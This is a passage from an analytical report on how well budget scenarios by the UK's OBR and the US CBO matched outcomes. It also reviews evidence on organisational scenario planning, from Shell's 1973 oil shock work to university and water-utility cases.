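Inflation was the same in all three scenarios. The OBR expected the pandemic to reduce both demand and supply, so it saw little pressure on prices apart from movements in energy costs. It also assumed that the Bank of England would bring inflation back to 2 per cent in every scenario. In the event, demand recovered faster than supply, and energy prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The OBR also assumed, in line with financial markets, that interest rates would stay very low in all three scenarios. Bank Rate averaged 4.9 per cent in 2024-25, compared with 0.2 per cent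 in the central scenario.

The range of borrowing in the scenarios, from about 2 to 7 per cent of GDP, therefore reflected different amounts of economic damage at a single rate of inflation. Readers could easily have mistaken it for the full range of plausible borrowing. Debt interest in 2024-25 was £77 billion higher than in the central scenario, which was more than the gap of about £50 billion between central and downside borrowing. The OBR warned in the same report that higher debt would make the public finances more sensitive to interest rates, but it did not include a rise in rates in any of the scenarios. It could not have predicted the war, but it could have added a fourth scenario with higher inflation and interest rates without doing so.

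### A fairly good total from two large errors

Borrowing in 2024-25 was £152 billion, compared with £116 billion in the central scenario. The OBR calls this broadly in line, which is fair for a total projected five years earlier during a pandemic. But spending was £216 billion (20 per cent) higher than in the scenario, and receipts were £180 billion (19 per cent) higher.

Inflation raised both receipts and spending. Higher pay and prices brought in more tax, especially after the government froze personal tax thresholds in April 2021, and almost half the extra receipts came from income tax and National Insurance, a payroll tax. Inflation and higher interest rates also raised the cost of benefits and debt, and ministers increased departmental budgets. When forecast errors in receipts and spending share a cause, they often offset each other, but the size of the offset is unreliable. Later forecasts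 for the same year, from the OBR's evaluation, illustrate this.

| Date of projection | Borrowing expected in 2024-25 | Error in spending | Error in receipts | Error in borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 (central scenario) | £116bn | £216bn too low | £180bn too low | £36bn too low |
| March 2023 | £85bn | £101bn too low | £35bn too low | £66bn too low |
| March 2024 | £87bn | £64bn too low | Almost none | £65bn too low |

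The oldest projection, from July 2020, came closest on borrowing, although the OBR made it before inflation had started to rise. By March 2024 the OBR knew about the war and the rise in interest rates, and its spending error was less than a third as large. But its borrowing error was nearly twice as large, because higher receipts no longer offset any of the extra spending. Borrowing errors alone can therefore give a misleading picture of how well the OBR understood the public finances.

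The same thing happened for 2021-22. The central scenario put borrowing at £154 billion. Eight months later, in March 2021, the OBR forecast about £234 billion. The outcome was about £125 billion.

The choice of unit can also change the conclusion. In the central scenario, public debt reached 102 per cent of GDP in 2024-25, and the outcome was 93 per cent, so the OBR appears to have been too pessimistic. But debt in pounds was £173 billion higher than in the scenario, which makes the OBR appear too optimistic. The measures differ because inflation had made the economy much larger in money terms and statisticians had revised their estimates of GDP upwards.

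The OBR can't say how much of the £180 billion error in receipts came from its models and how much from its economic assumptions, because it has no sensitivity estimates that match the July 2020 scenario. Any office that publishes a scenario should therefore keep a working copy of the model it used, so that staff can later rerun it with the actual figures.

### Lessons from the 2022 energy shock

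The OBR does have the necessary estimates for its March 2023 forecast. It made that forecast about a year after the invasion, which makes it a better test of how well the OBR understood the energy shock. The table divides the error for 2024-25 by cause.

| Cause | Effect on receipts | Effect on spending | Effect on borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy differed from forecast | +£68bn | +£40bn | −£28bn |
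| Government changed policy | −£22bn | +£32bn | +£54bn |
| Other forecasting differences | −£10bn | +£29bn | +£39bn |
| **Total, with small reclassifications** | **+£35bn** | **+£101bn** | **+£66bn** |

On these figures, the economic surprises reduced borrowing, because extra inflation and pay growth raised tax revenue by more than spending on benefits and debt interest. Borrowing was still higher than forecast because ministers cut National Insurance and raised departmental spending, and because of errors that neither the economy nor policy explains. But the table probably understates the damage inflation did to the public finances. The OBR counts all of the increase in departmental budgets as a policy change, although part of it was a response to inflation.

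The OBR's main lessons from the shock concern the assumptions that a scenario should vary.

**Energy prices.** The market expectations that the OBR uses to forecast energy prices were badly wrong in both directions. Gas prices in 2022-23 were five times as high as markets had expected in March 2021, and about 40 per cent lower than expected in March 2022. In 2023-24 prices were about half the level in the March 2023 forecast. That forecast came with a higher-price and a lower-price scenario, and the outcome was much closer to the lower one than to the central forecast. This is a good argument for publishing scenarios, since an office committed to using market prices can't easily use its own view in the central forecast.

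In March 2022 the OBR assumed that second-round effects, the knock-on effects on wages and other prices, would add a quarter to the direct effect of higher energy prices on inflation. A year later it concluded that they added about half. If energy directly adds 4 percentage points to inflation, the total is 5 points on the old assumption and 6 on the new one. The OBR suggests that second-round effects were stronger because inflation was already high and because staff shortages let workers win larger pay rises. More households also had fixed-rate mortgages than in earlier periods of rising interest rates, so higher rates took longer to reduce spending.

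The costs came before most of the extra tax. Interest on index-linked debt rose from £36 billion in 2021-22 to £68 billion the next year, and new support for households and businesses cost £51 billion, net of windfall taxes on energy producers. Income tax receipts rose from £225 billion to £277 billion over two years. Compared with the OBR's October 2021 forecast, borrowing was £44 billion higher in 2022-23 and £73 billion higher in 2023-24. A scenario would need to show each year to capture both the early costs and the later recovery in receipts.

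The OBR also concluded that it should report the pressure on departmental budgets alongside its central forecast, as it did when it built its October 2026 energy scenarios in layers. These lessons all come from a single shock, and the OBR cautions that the next one will differ.

### CBO's surplus scenarios of 2001

In January 2001 the US government was running a surplus, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projected that surpluses over 2002 to 2011 would total $5.6 trillion. Economists were unsure whether the rapid growth of the late 1990s would last, so CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2001) included two other scenarios.

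| | Optimistic | Baseline | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth a year | 3.2% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Income tax as a share of taxable income, 2011 | 17.5% | 15.5% | 13.3% |
| Growth of Medicare and Medicaid spending | 1 point slower | | 1 point faster |
| **Ten-year surplus** | **$8.9tn** | **$5.6tn** | **$1.6tn** |

The government then ran a deficit every year. CBO (2011), which still had to project the final year, estimated that the deficits totalled $6.2 trillion, almost $8 trillion worse than the pessimistic scenario.

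However, all three scenarios assumed that tax and spending policies would not change, and CBO attributed $8.5 trillion of the difference from its baseline to new legislation. Economic and technical changes accounted for the other $3.3 trillion. Without the new laws, the ten-year surplus would have been about $2.3 trillion, between the pessimistic scenario and the baseline. Subtracting only the economic and technical changes from the baseline gives a worse match with the scenarios in individual years than over the full ten years.

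| $ billion | Baseline | Pessimistic | Outcome without new laws | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | +313 | +238 | −8 | −158 |
| 2003 | +359 | +215 | −13 | −378 |
| 2006 | +505 | +152 | +385 | −248 |
| 2009 | +710 | +144 | 0 | −1,413 |
| **2002–2011** | **+5,610** | **+1,627** | **+2,281** | **−6,239** |

Even without the new laws, the budget would have been worse than in CBO's pessimistic scenario in four of the ten years (2002, 2003, 2004 and 2009). CBO had built its scenarios by varying long-run trends, and growth in the pessimistic one never fell below 2 per cent. It reasoned that an average recession would barely change the ten-year total. That may be true, but Congress sets spending every year and had no scenario for a sudden slump.

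CBO's fan chart, which it based on past errors, had a similar problem, because the large misses came early, when the fan was still narrow. The average error in forecasts for the following year had been 1.1 per cent of GDP, or about $120 billion for 2002. On a normal curve, a 90 per cent range would extend roughly $250 billion either side of the baseline, but the economic and technical error for 2002 was $321 billion. For 2006, five years ahead, the average past error was equivalent to $412 billion, but the economic and technical error was only $120 billion. CBO had warned that the short-term outlook was particularly uncertain because the economy was weakening.

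Technical errors made up almost four-fifths of the combined economic and technical error for 2002 to 2006, according to a table from CRS (2006), the research service of the US Congress. Technical errors are those that remain after allowing for the economy, for example in the amount of tax that people pay on a given income. CBO was therefore right to vary the tax share of income as well as productivity in its scenarios.

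Setting aside the $8.5 trillion requires caution because CBO calls the split a very rough approximation. It counted the 2008 bank rescue as $189 billion of new spending, its original estimate, although by 2011 it expected the cost to be $19 billion. Correcting this would reduce the surplus without new laws to about $2.1 trillion, still above the pessimistic scenario.

The other, more serious reason is that the projections may have influenced the new laws. Lansing's *Uncertainties in Projecting Federal Budget Surpluses* (2001), a letter from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, observed that politicians were using CBO's baseline as the starting point for plans to cut taxes, repay debt or spend more. Congress passed a large tax cut that year, which CBO estimated would reduce revenue by $1.2 trillion by 2011. If the projected surplus helped the tax cut to pass, the projection contributed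 to its own error. Removing the effects of new laws is then a fair way to assess CBO's economists, but a poor way to judge whether the scenarios protected legislators from overconfidence. CBO did try to warn them. CBPP's *Surpluses or Deficits?* (2001) noted that CBO thought both alternative scenarios were well within the range of uncertainty.

### How the scoring method affects the record

In July 2021 CBO underestimated revenue for 2022 by 10 per cent and spending by 5 per cent, but these errors partly offset each other, so its projected deficit was wrong by only 0.8 per cent of GDP. According to CBO's *Accuracy of Projections*, in May 2022 it overestimated revenue for 2023 by 11 per cent and underestimated spending by 9 per cent. The revenue error was about as large as the year before, but this time both errors made the deficit larger than projected, by an unusually large 3.9 per cent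 of GDP.

A forecaster's apparent accuracy over longer periods depends partly on whether its errors include the effects of policy changes. CBO's review of its projections from 1984 to 2023 found that they tended to overestimate deficits. The OBR reported in January 2023 that it had typically underestimated borrowing three years ahead, by 1.1 per cent of GDP. CBO's figures exclude the effects of new laws, whereas the OBR's include later decisions by ministers, such as the increases in departmental spending between the 2016 Brexit referendum and the 2019 election. The pandemic and the OBR's optimism about productivity also contributed to its underestimates, so the method explains only part of the difference between the two records.

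A legislator deciding whether to trust CBO's economic assumptions should look at its forecast errors with the effects of new laws removed. A bond investor who wants to know how much the government will borrow needs the errors with those effects included, which can be several times larger. CBO estimates that legislation caused more than 70 per cent of the swing from the surpluses it projected in 2001 to the deficits that followed.

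## What scenario planning has done for organisations

Unlike budget offices, scenario planners mostly don't aim for accuracy and instead claim benefits such as better-informed managers and faster reactions in a crisis. Most of the evidence for these benefits comes from people who run such exercises, and their favourite example is Shell's experience of the 1973 oil shock.

### From Herman Kahn to Shell

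Herman Kahn popularised scenarios in the United States after studying nuclear war at the research organisation RAND. Gaston Berger, Bertrand de Jouvenel and others developed a similar practice in France at about the same time. According to *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), American planners came to attach likelihoods to their scenarios, while French planners concentrated on what should happen. Wilkinson had been on Shell's scenario team and Kupers had been a Shell executive, and they interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the team for a history of it.

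Shell turned to scenarios partly because it was unhappy with its forecasts. In 1965 it introduced a computer system that planned the whole business six years ahead, from the oil well to the petrol station. Many of Shell's commitments lasted far longer than six years, and the forecasts were often wrong even within that period. Also in 1965, the company put Ted Newland, a long-serving employee, in a small office and told him to think about the future. Pierre Wack, an economist at Shell's French subsidiary who knew Kahn's work, joined him in London in about 1971.

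Wack had already tried scenarios in France. He combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would open up the oil market. The four combinations were little help because they led to obvious strategies that contradicted one another. Working out all four in as much detail as a normal plan would also have almost quadrupled his team's work.

### What Wack wrote about the 1973 oil shock

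*Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes three rounds of work at Shell. In 1971 Wack's team prepared four scenarios with different economic growth rates and oil prices. The scenarios were consistent and covered a wide range, but senior managers could not see how to use them.

The team then asked what each oil-producing country would want. It projected that Iran's reserves would grow for five years and then shrink, so Iran would eventually gain more from raising prices than from pumping more oil. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but would soon earn more than it could usefully spend. No country had both ample reserves and a use for all the money those reserves could bring in. The team concluded that producers would limit supply and prices would rise substantially.

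In September 1972 Wack's team at Shell presented six scenarios in two groups. The first group assumed a disruption to oil supplies in 1975, when a price agreement with the producers was due for renegotiation. The second assumed there would be enough oil, mainly to show managers how unlikely that was. One scenario in this group needed three "miracles". First, explorers would have to find enough oil in every region, although Shell's staff put the chance in each region at 30 per cent. Even with only three regions, the chance of finding enough in all of them would be 0.3³, or less than 3 per cent, if discoveries were independent. Second, the producers would have to run down their reserves willingly. Third, no war or accident could interrupt supply, because there would be no spare capacity. The team generally avoided probabilities, but evidently found one useful for showing that an optimistic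 scenario was unlikely.

Shell's top managers decided to extend the use of scenarios and to warn the governments of the main oil-consuming countries. But over the following months, Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. In 1973 his team began to treat an oil disruption as certain, without knowing when it would come or how far prices would rise. In October Arab producers imposed an embargo, and oil prices roughly quadrupled within months. Wack wrote that these events soon convinced any managers who still had doubts.

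He therefore claimed less than his admirers do. His team was right about the direction of prices and much of the cause, but its 1972 scenarios put the disruption about two years too late, and most decision centres did not act on the warning when they first heard it. Wilkinson and Kupers found "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating events better than other companies, and call the story about the 1970s "mythology". Their admission is more convincing because both had worked for Shell and admired the practice. The magazine strategy+business, however, credits scenario planning with alerting Shell's directors in advance to the 1973 crisis, the 1979 price shock, the 1986 collapse in prices, the fall of the Soviet Union and the rise of Muslim radicalism.

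Shell's managers may still have reacted faster once the crisis began. Wack argued that they shared a picture of what was happening, so subsidiaries from Finland to New Zealand could adapt without waiting for instructions. This is plausible, but his article doesn't compare Shell's results with those of other oil companies. The team's work in 2008 is a clearer example of preparation. Within days of the collapse of Lehman Brothers, the team presented recession scenarios to Shell's executive committee. The scenarios were more credible because the team had already traced the effects of a deep recession through its energy model, although that model did not include the American shale gas boom.

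Shell has come close to ending scenario planning at least three times. In the 1980s its top managers largely ignored the scenarios, so the scenario team interviewed executives at length about what worried them. From 1989 the team also usually wrote two scenarios, because managers given three tended to choose the middle one as a best guess. Budgets with best, base and worst columns carry the same risk.

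### Five claimed benefits

Advocates claim at least five benefits for scenario planning. The table shows what each would mean at the invented university and what evidence would support it.

| Claimed benefit | At the invented university | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Trustees realise how much tuition depends on out-of-state students | Managers change their assumptions and the change lasts |
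| Agreement | Admissions and finance plan for the same enrolment | Departments' plans become consistent |
| Preparedness | The university signs flexible contracts before a recession | It acts sooner, or loses less, than similar universities |
| Accuracy | The registrar's enrolment forecasts improve | Errors are smaller than without scenarios |
| Financial results | Balances improve over several years | Balances improve more than at similar universities that did not use scenarios |

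Reviews of the research mostly find the evidence weak. Balarezo and Nielsen (2017), in *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention*, found 409 academic articles and kept the 137 that offered theory, data or detailed cases. Hardly any had large samples, so the results could not be combined statistically. They judged the evidence of benefits insufficient and potentially unreliable, because much of it consists of practitioners' accounts of their own projects. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, add that most writers describe how to do scenario planning and simply assert that it works. *Scenario planning for climate adaptation and management* (2024) reviews earlier reviews, mainly to standardise the method. That could eventually make results easier to compare, which is difficult now because the exercises vary so widely.

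According to Balarezo and Nielsen, people first learn from scenario planning, then make better decisions, and only then improve the organisation's performance. Most of the good evidence is about learning. The claim that scenario planning makes forecasts more accurate has the least support. In experiments on judgement, reading scenarios could make forecasts worse, and training in the method improved them only slightly.

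### Financial results and preparedness

The most direct evidence on financial performance comes from a study of UK water companies and IT consultancies by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001), which linked scenario planning to faster growth, higher returns on capital and higher profits. Phadnis et al. (2017) point out that the design does not rule out the opposite explanation, that stronger firms are more likely to take up scenario planning. A water company struggling to pay its lenders, for example, probably can't afford a planning department. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow similar firms from before some of them adopted the practice.

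The influence of scenario planning is easier to trace in individual decisions. In 2001 the delivery company UPS bought a chain of shops, and MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* credits the purchase to one of four scenarios UPS managers had considered, which described a deregulated, global market. The example suggests that a scenario can influence a large purchase, but it doesn't establish that the purchase was wise or that UPS would not have made it anyway.

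Only one of these studies tested whether scenario planning makes organisations quicker to adapt. Chermack, Lindsey and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Perceptions of Organizational Agility*, ran exercises of about four months in four organisations. At the first workshop and at the end of the last one, 42 participants rated how well their organisation set strategy, noticed change, tested ideas and put them into practice. The four average ratings each changed by at most 0.11 points on a scale of 0 to 6, and no change was statistically significant. The margins of error rule out an average change of more than about a third of a point.

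The study is weak evidence that scenario planning has no effect on agility. It had no comparison group, and the participants gave their second ratings before they had time to act on what they had learned. Their ratings were also impressions, and a manager who has spent four months imagining threats might well judge the organisation less agile even if it had improved. But the result counts against claims that scenario planning quickly makes an organisation feel more adaptable.

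### Learning and agreement

There is better evidence that scenario planning helps people learn, at least those who take part. Gary Bowman, a management researcher, described one case on the LSE business blog. A group of UK public bodies, which he calls "Northshire", based their main strategy on a scenario exercise. Together they employed 35,000 people and had a budget of £1.6 billion a year. The senior people who took part came to think about shared problems in similar ways, even though they worked for different bodies. The written scenarios had little effect on anyone else. Staff in each organisation had their own priorities and many other strategy documents, so the scenarios were overlooked.

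Wack had the same problem in 1972, when his scenarios interested Shell's managers without changing what most of them did. After that he aimed to change how managers saw the world, rather than just to produce a good document. If the invented university's trustees and deans spend two days on a recession scenario, they may agree on which posts to leave vacant, but a head of department who receives the scenario as an attachment will probably carry on as before.

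Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues, in *Scenario planning interventions in organizations*, describe workshops that led a Glasgow company to a new strategy. The company bottled whisky for its parent group and for other brands, and its managers mainly wanted to bottle 25 per cent more. During the workshops, with an outsider to challenge them, they realised that they were carrying other companies' risks. They paid for large stocks of empty bottles and labels, and rearranged production whenever a customer ordered at short notice. They had thought of this flexibility as their advantage. Eighteen months later, a director reported that the company had changed from an independent bottler into the unit that managed supplies for the whole group. The researchers ran the workshops themselves, and a new strategy does not show a financial gain, but the managers clearly learned something and acted on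 it.

### Exercises that failed

Consultants have little reason to publish their failures, so the few published accounts are valuable. Hodgkinson and Wright (2002) describe their own "largely unsuccessful" attempt at scenario planning with a private company in *Confronting strategic inertia in a top management team*. The company's nine senior managers already knew that their main product would become obsolete, but attempts to diversify had gone badly. The scenarios confirmed that new technology would replace the product. None of the managers' alternative strategies worked across the range of scenarios, and the company carried on as before.

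Hodgkinson and Wright explain this with a psychological theory that when every option looks dangerous, people put off the decision, pass the responsibility to someone else, or exaggerate the merits of what they are already doing. In interviews before the exercise, the managers had done all three. Some said there was no hurry, and others said the decision belonged to the board. The scenarios then made the danger more vivid without offering a way out.

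O'Keefe and Wright, in *Non-receptive organizational contexts and scenario planning interventions*, report a second failure, at a maker of electronic engine controls. The company planned to raise its capacity from 20,000 units a year to as many as 100,000, and to pay for this by selling its most profitable division. In less than a year, its main customer had cut its forecast from 5,000 units a month to 2,700 (from 60,000 a year to 32,400). A simple sensitivity analysis would have shown the danger.

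The researchers interviewed six directors and circulated a 22-page report of their anonymous comments. Five of the six thought the expansion was risky, but the chief executive did not. After the report revealed this disagreement, four directors dropped out, including the chief executive. The other two helped complete four scenarios, which suggested that other options were better than the expansion. By January 2006 one of the two had left the company and the other had in effect lost rank, although the planned sale of the division may have had more to do with this than the exercise.

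A lack of information was not the main obstacle at either company. Wright and colleagues suggest interviewing managers beforehand to find out whether an exercise is likely to work. At the whisky bottler, for example, the interviews showed that managers believed a better strategy was available. The advice is sensible but rests on a handful of cases, and the researchers already knew how each exercise had ended when they applied the theory to the interviews. Nobody has shown that interviews can predict failure.

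Scenarios for public policy can also fail because they contain irrelevant information, lack support from key people, have weak links to the organisation that should use them, or neglect how that organisation works, according to a European Environment Agency report that reviews 52 studies. *Scenario Planning, Strategic Practice and Top Management Team Hyperopia* (MacKay et al., 2012) raises, as a question for research, whether leaders who rely too much on scenarios become long-sighted and neglect the present. A university that writes scenarios for 2050 while its assumptions register is out of date has reason to worry about this.

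### How many organisations use it, and what it costs

Companies tend to take up scenario planning after a shock. Balarezo and Nielsen cite a 1983 study of US firms whose use of scenarios rose substantially after a series of shocks, and a 1984 survey of 166 firms that linked scenarios to unpredictable business conditions. The consulting firm Bain reported another surge after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. Wilkinson and Kupers quote Bain's finding that 65 per cent of companies expected to use scenario planning in 2011. Some of those companies may not have gone on to use it, and companies may apply the name to anything from a year of workshops to three columns in a spreadsheet.

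Less is known about how often people give up scenario planning. Ramirez, Bhatti and Tapinose (2019), in *Exploring How Experience and Learning Curves Decrease the Time Invested*, surveyed 575 graduates of an executive course on scenario planning and received 162 usable replies. Of those who replied, 27 (one in six) had not taken part in an exercise since the course. The true share is probably higher, because people who had never used the training had less reason to reply. Among those who had taken part, about a quarter had done so only once.

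The survey also covers 128 exercises, at least half of which lasted more than a month. The typical respondent, usually the lead facilitator, spent 20 to 40 per cent of their working time on the exercise while it was under way. Respondents spent less time than they had wanted to in 62 cases and more in only five. Ramirez and colleagues conclude that scenario planning takes less time than people expect. But the survey asked about the time respondents wanted to spend, not the time they expected to spend, and those who spent less than they wanted may have been too busy to do more.

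They also conclude that experience shortens the work, but their figures give mixed support. Respondents with more years of practice since the course spent a smaller share of their time on an exercise. But those who had worked on more exercises spent a larger share, as did those in organisations that did more scenario planning, although both correlations were weak. An organisation that expects its second exercise to take much less time than its first may be disappointed.

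Most of the cost is likely to be the participants' time. Suppose a planner who costs the invented university $100,000 a year spends 30 per cent of three months on an exercise, at a cost of $7,500. If 12 senior managers, who cost $200,000 a year each, attend for four of their 220 working days, their time costs about $44,000. The university could save money by inviting fewer managers, but the Northshire case suggests that those who don't attend learn very little.

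### The pandemic and the funding shocks of 2025 and 2026

Universities often used the word "scenario" in 2020. In April the education specialists Edward Maloney and Joshua Kim published in Inside Higher Ed a list of 15 scenarios for the autumn term, ranging from a normal return to teaching entirely online. Most were choices a university could make, such as starting term late or bringing back only first-year students, rather than accounts of what the virus might do. Such a list helps managers consider more options, but they also need to know which would still work if infections rose. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill opened in person on 10 August and moved undergraduate teaching online within ten days.

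It is hard to tell how much scenario planning helped universities during the COVID-19 pandemic. They could switch to online teaching in the autumn of 2020 largely because they had already done so in the spring. Congress also gave US colleges and their students about $76 billion in emergency aid, so a university that had planned badly might still have balanced its budget. A fair test would compare similar universities that received similar aid but planned differently.

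In February 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the main US government funder of medical research, announced that it would pay no more than 15 per cent on top of each grant for overheads, such as laboratories and administration. A university with $100 million of research costs and an agreed rate of 55 per cent would have lost about $40 million a year. Stanford and several other universities froze hiring while the cap was in dispute, and the courts blocked it. The freezes gave the universities time but left posts empty because of a cut that had not taken effect.

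A sensitivity analysis would have been enough to estimate that loss, but the same administration and its allies in Congress also wanted higher taxes on large endowments and tighter rules for foreign students. A university that looked at each change separately might have decided it could cope with any one of them without asking whether it could cope with all three at once.

Public bodies that build things can gain in a more measurable way, by delaying expenditure until they know more. CWN's *The cost of getting the future wrong* (2026) describes Canadian water utilities that increasingly treat scenario planning as a tool for managing financial risk. (CWN is the Canadian Water Network.) The utilities are encouraged to build first what they would need in almost any future, and to delay or stage projects that depend on uncertain conditions. Suppose a treatment plant would cost $50 million today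 and $55 million in five years, and there is a 40 per cent chance that the town will grow enough to need it. Waiting has an expected cost of:

40% × $55 million = $22 million

Waiting saves the utility $28 million on average, minus the cost of any shortages if the town grows before the plant is ready. As with the university's flexible contracts, the utility needs only a break-even probability to decide. Before counting shortages, waiting is cheaper unless the chance of growth is above about 90 per cent.
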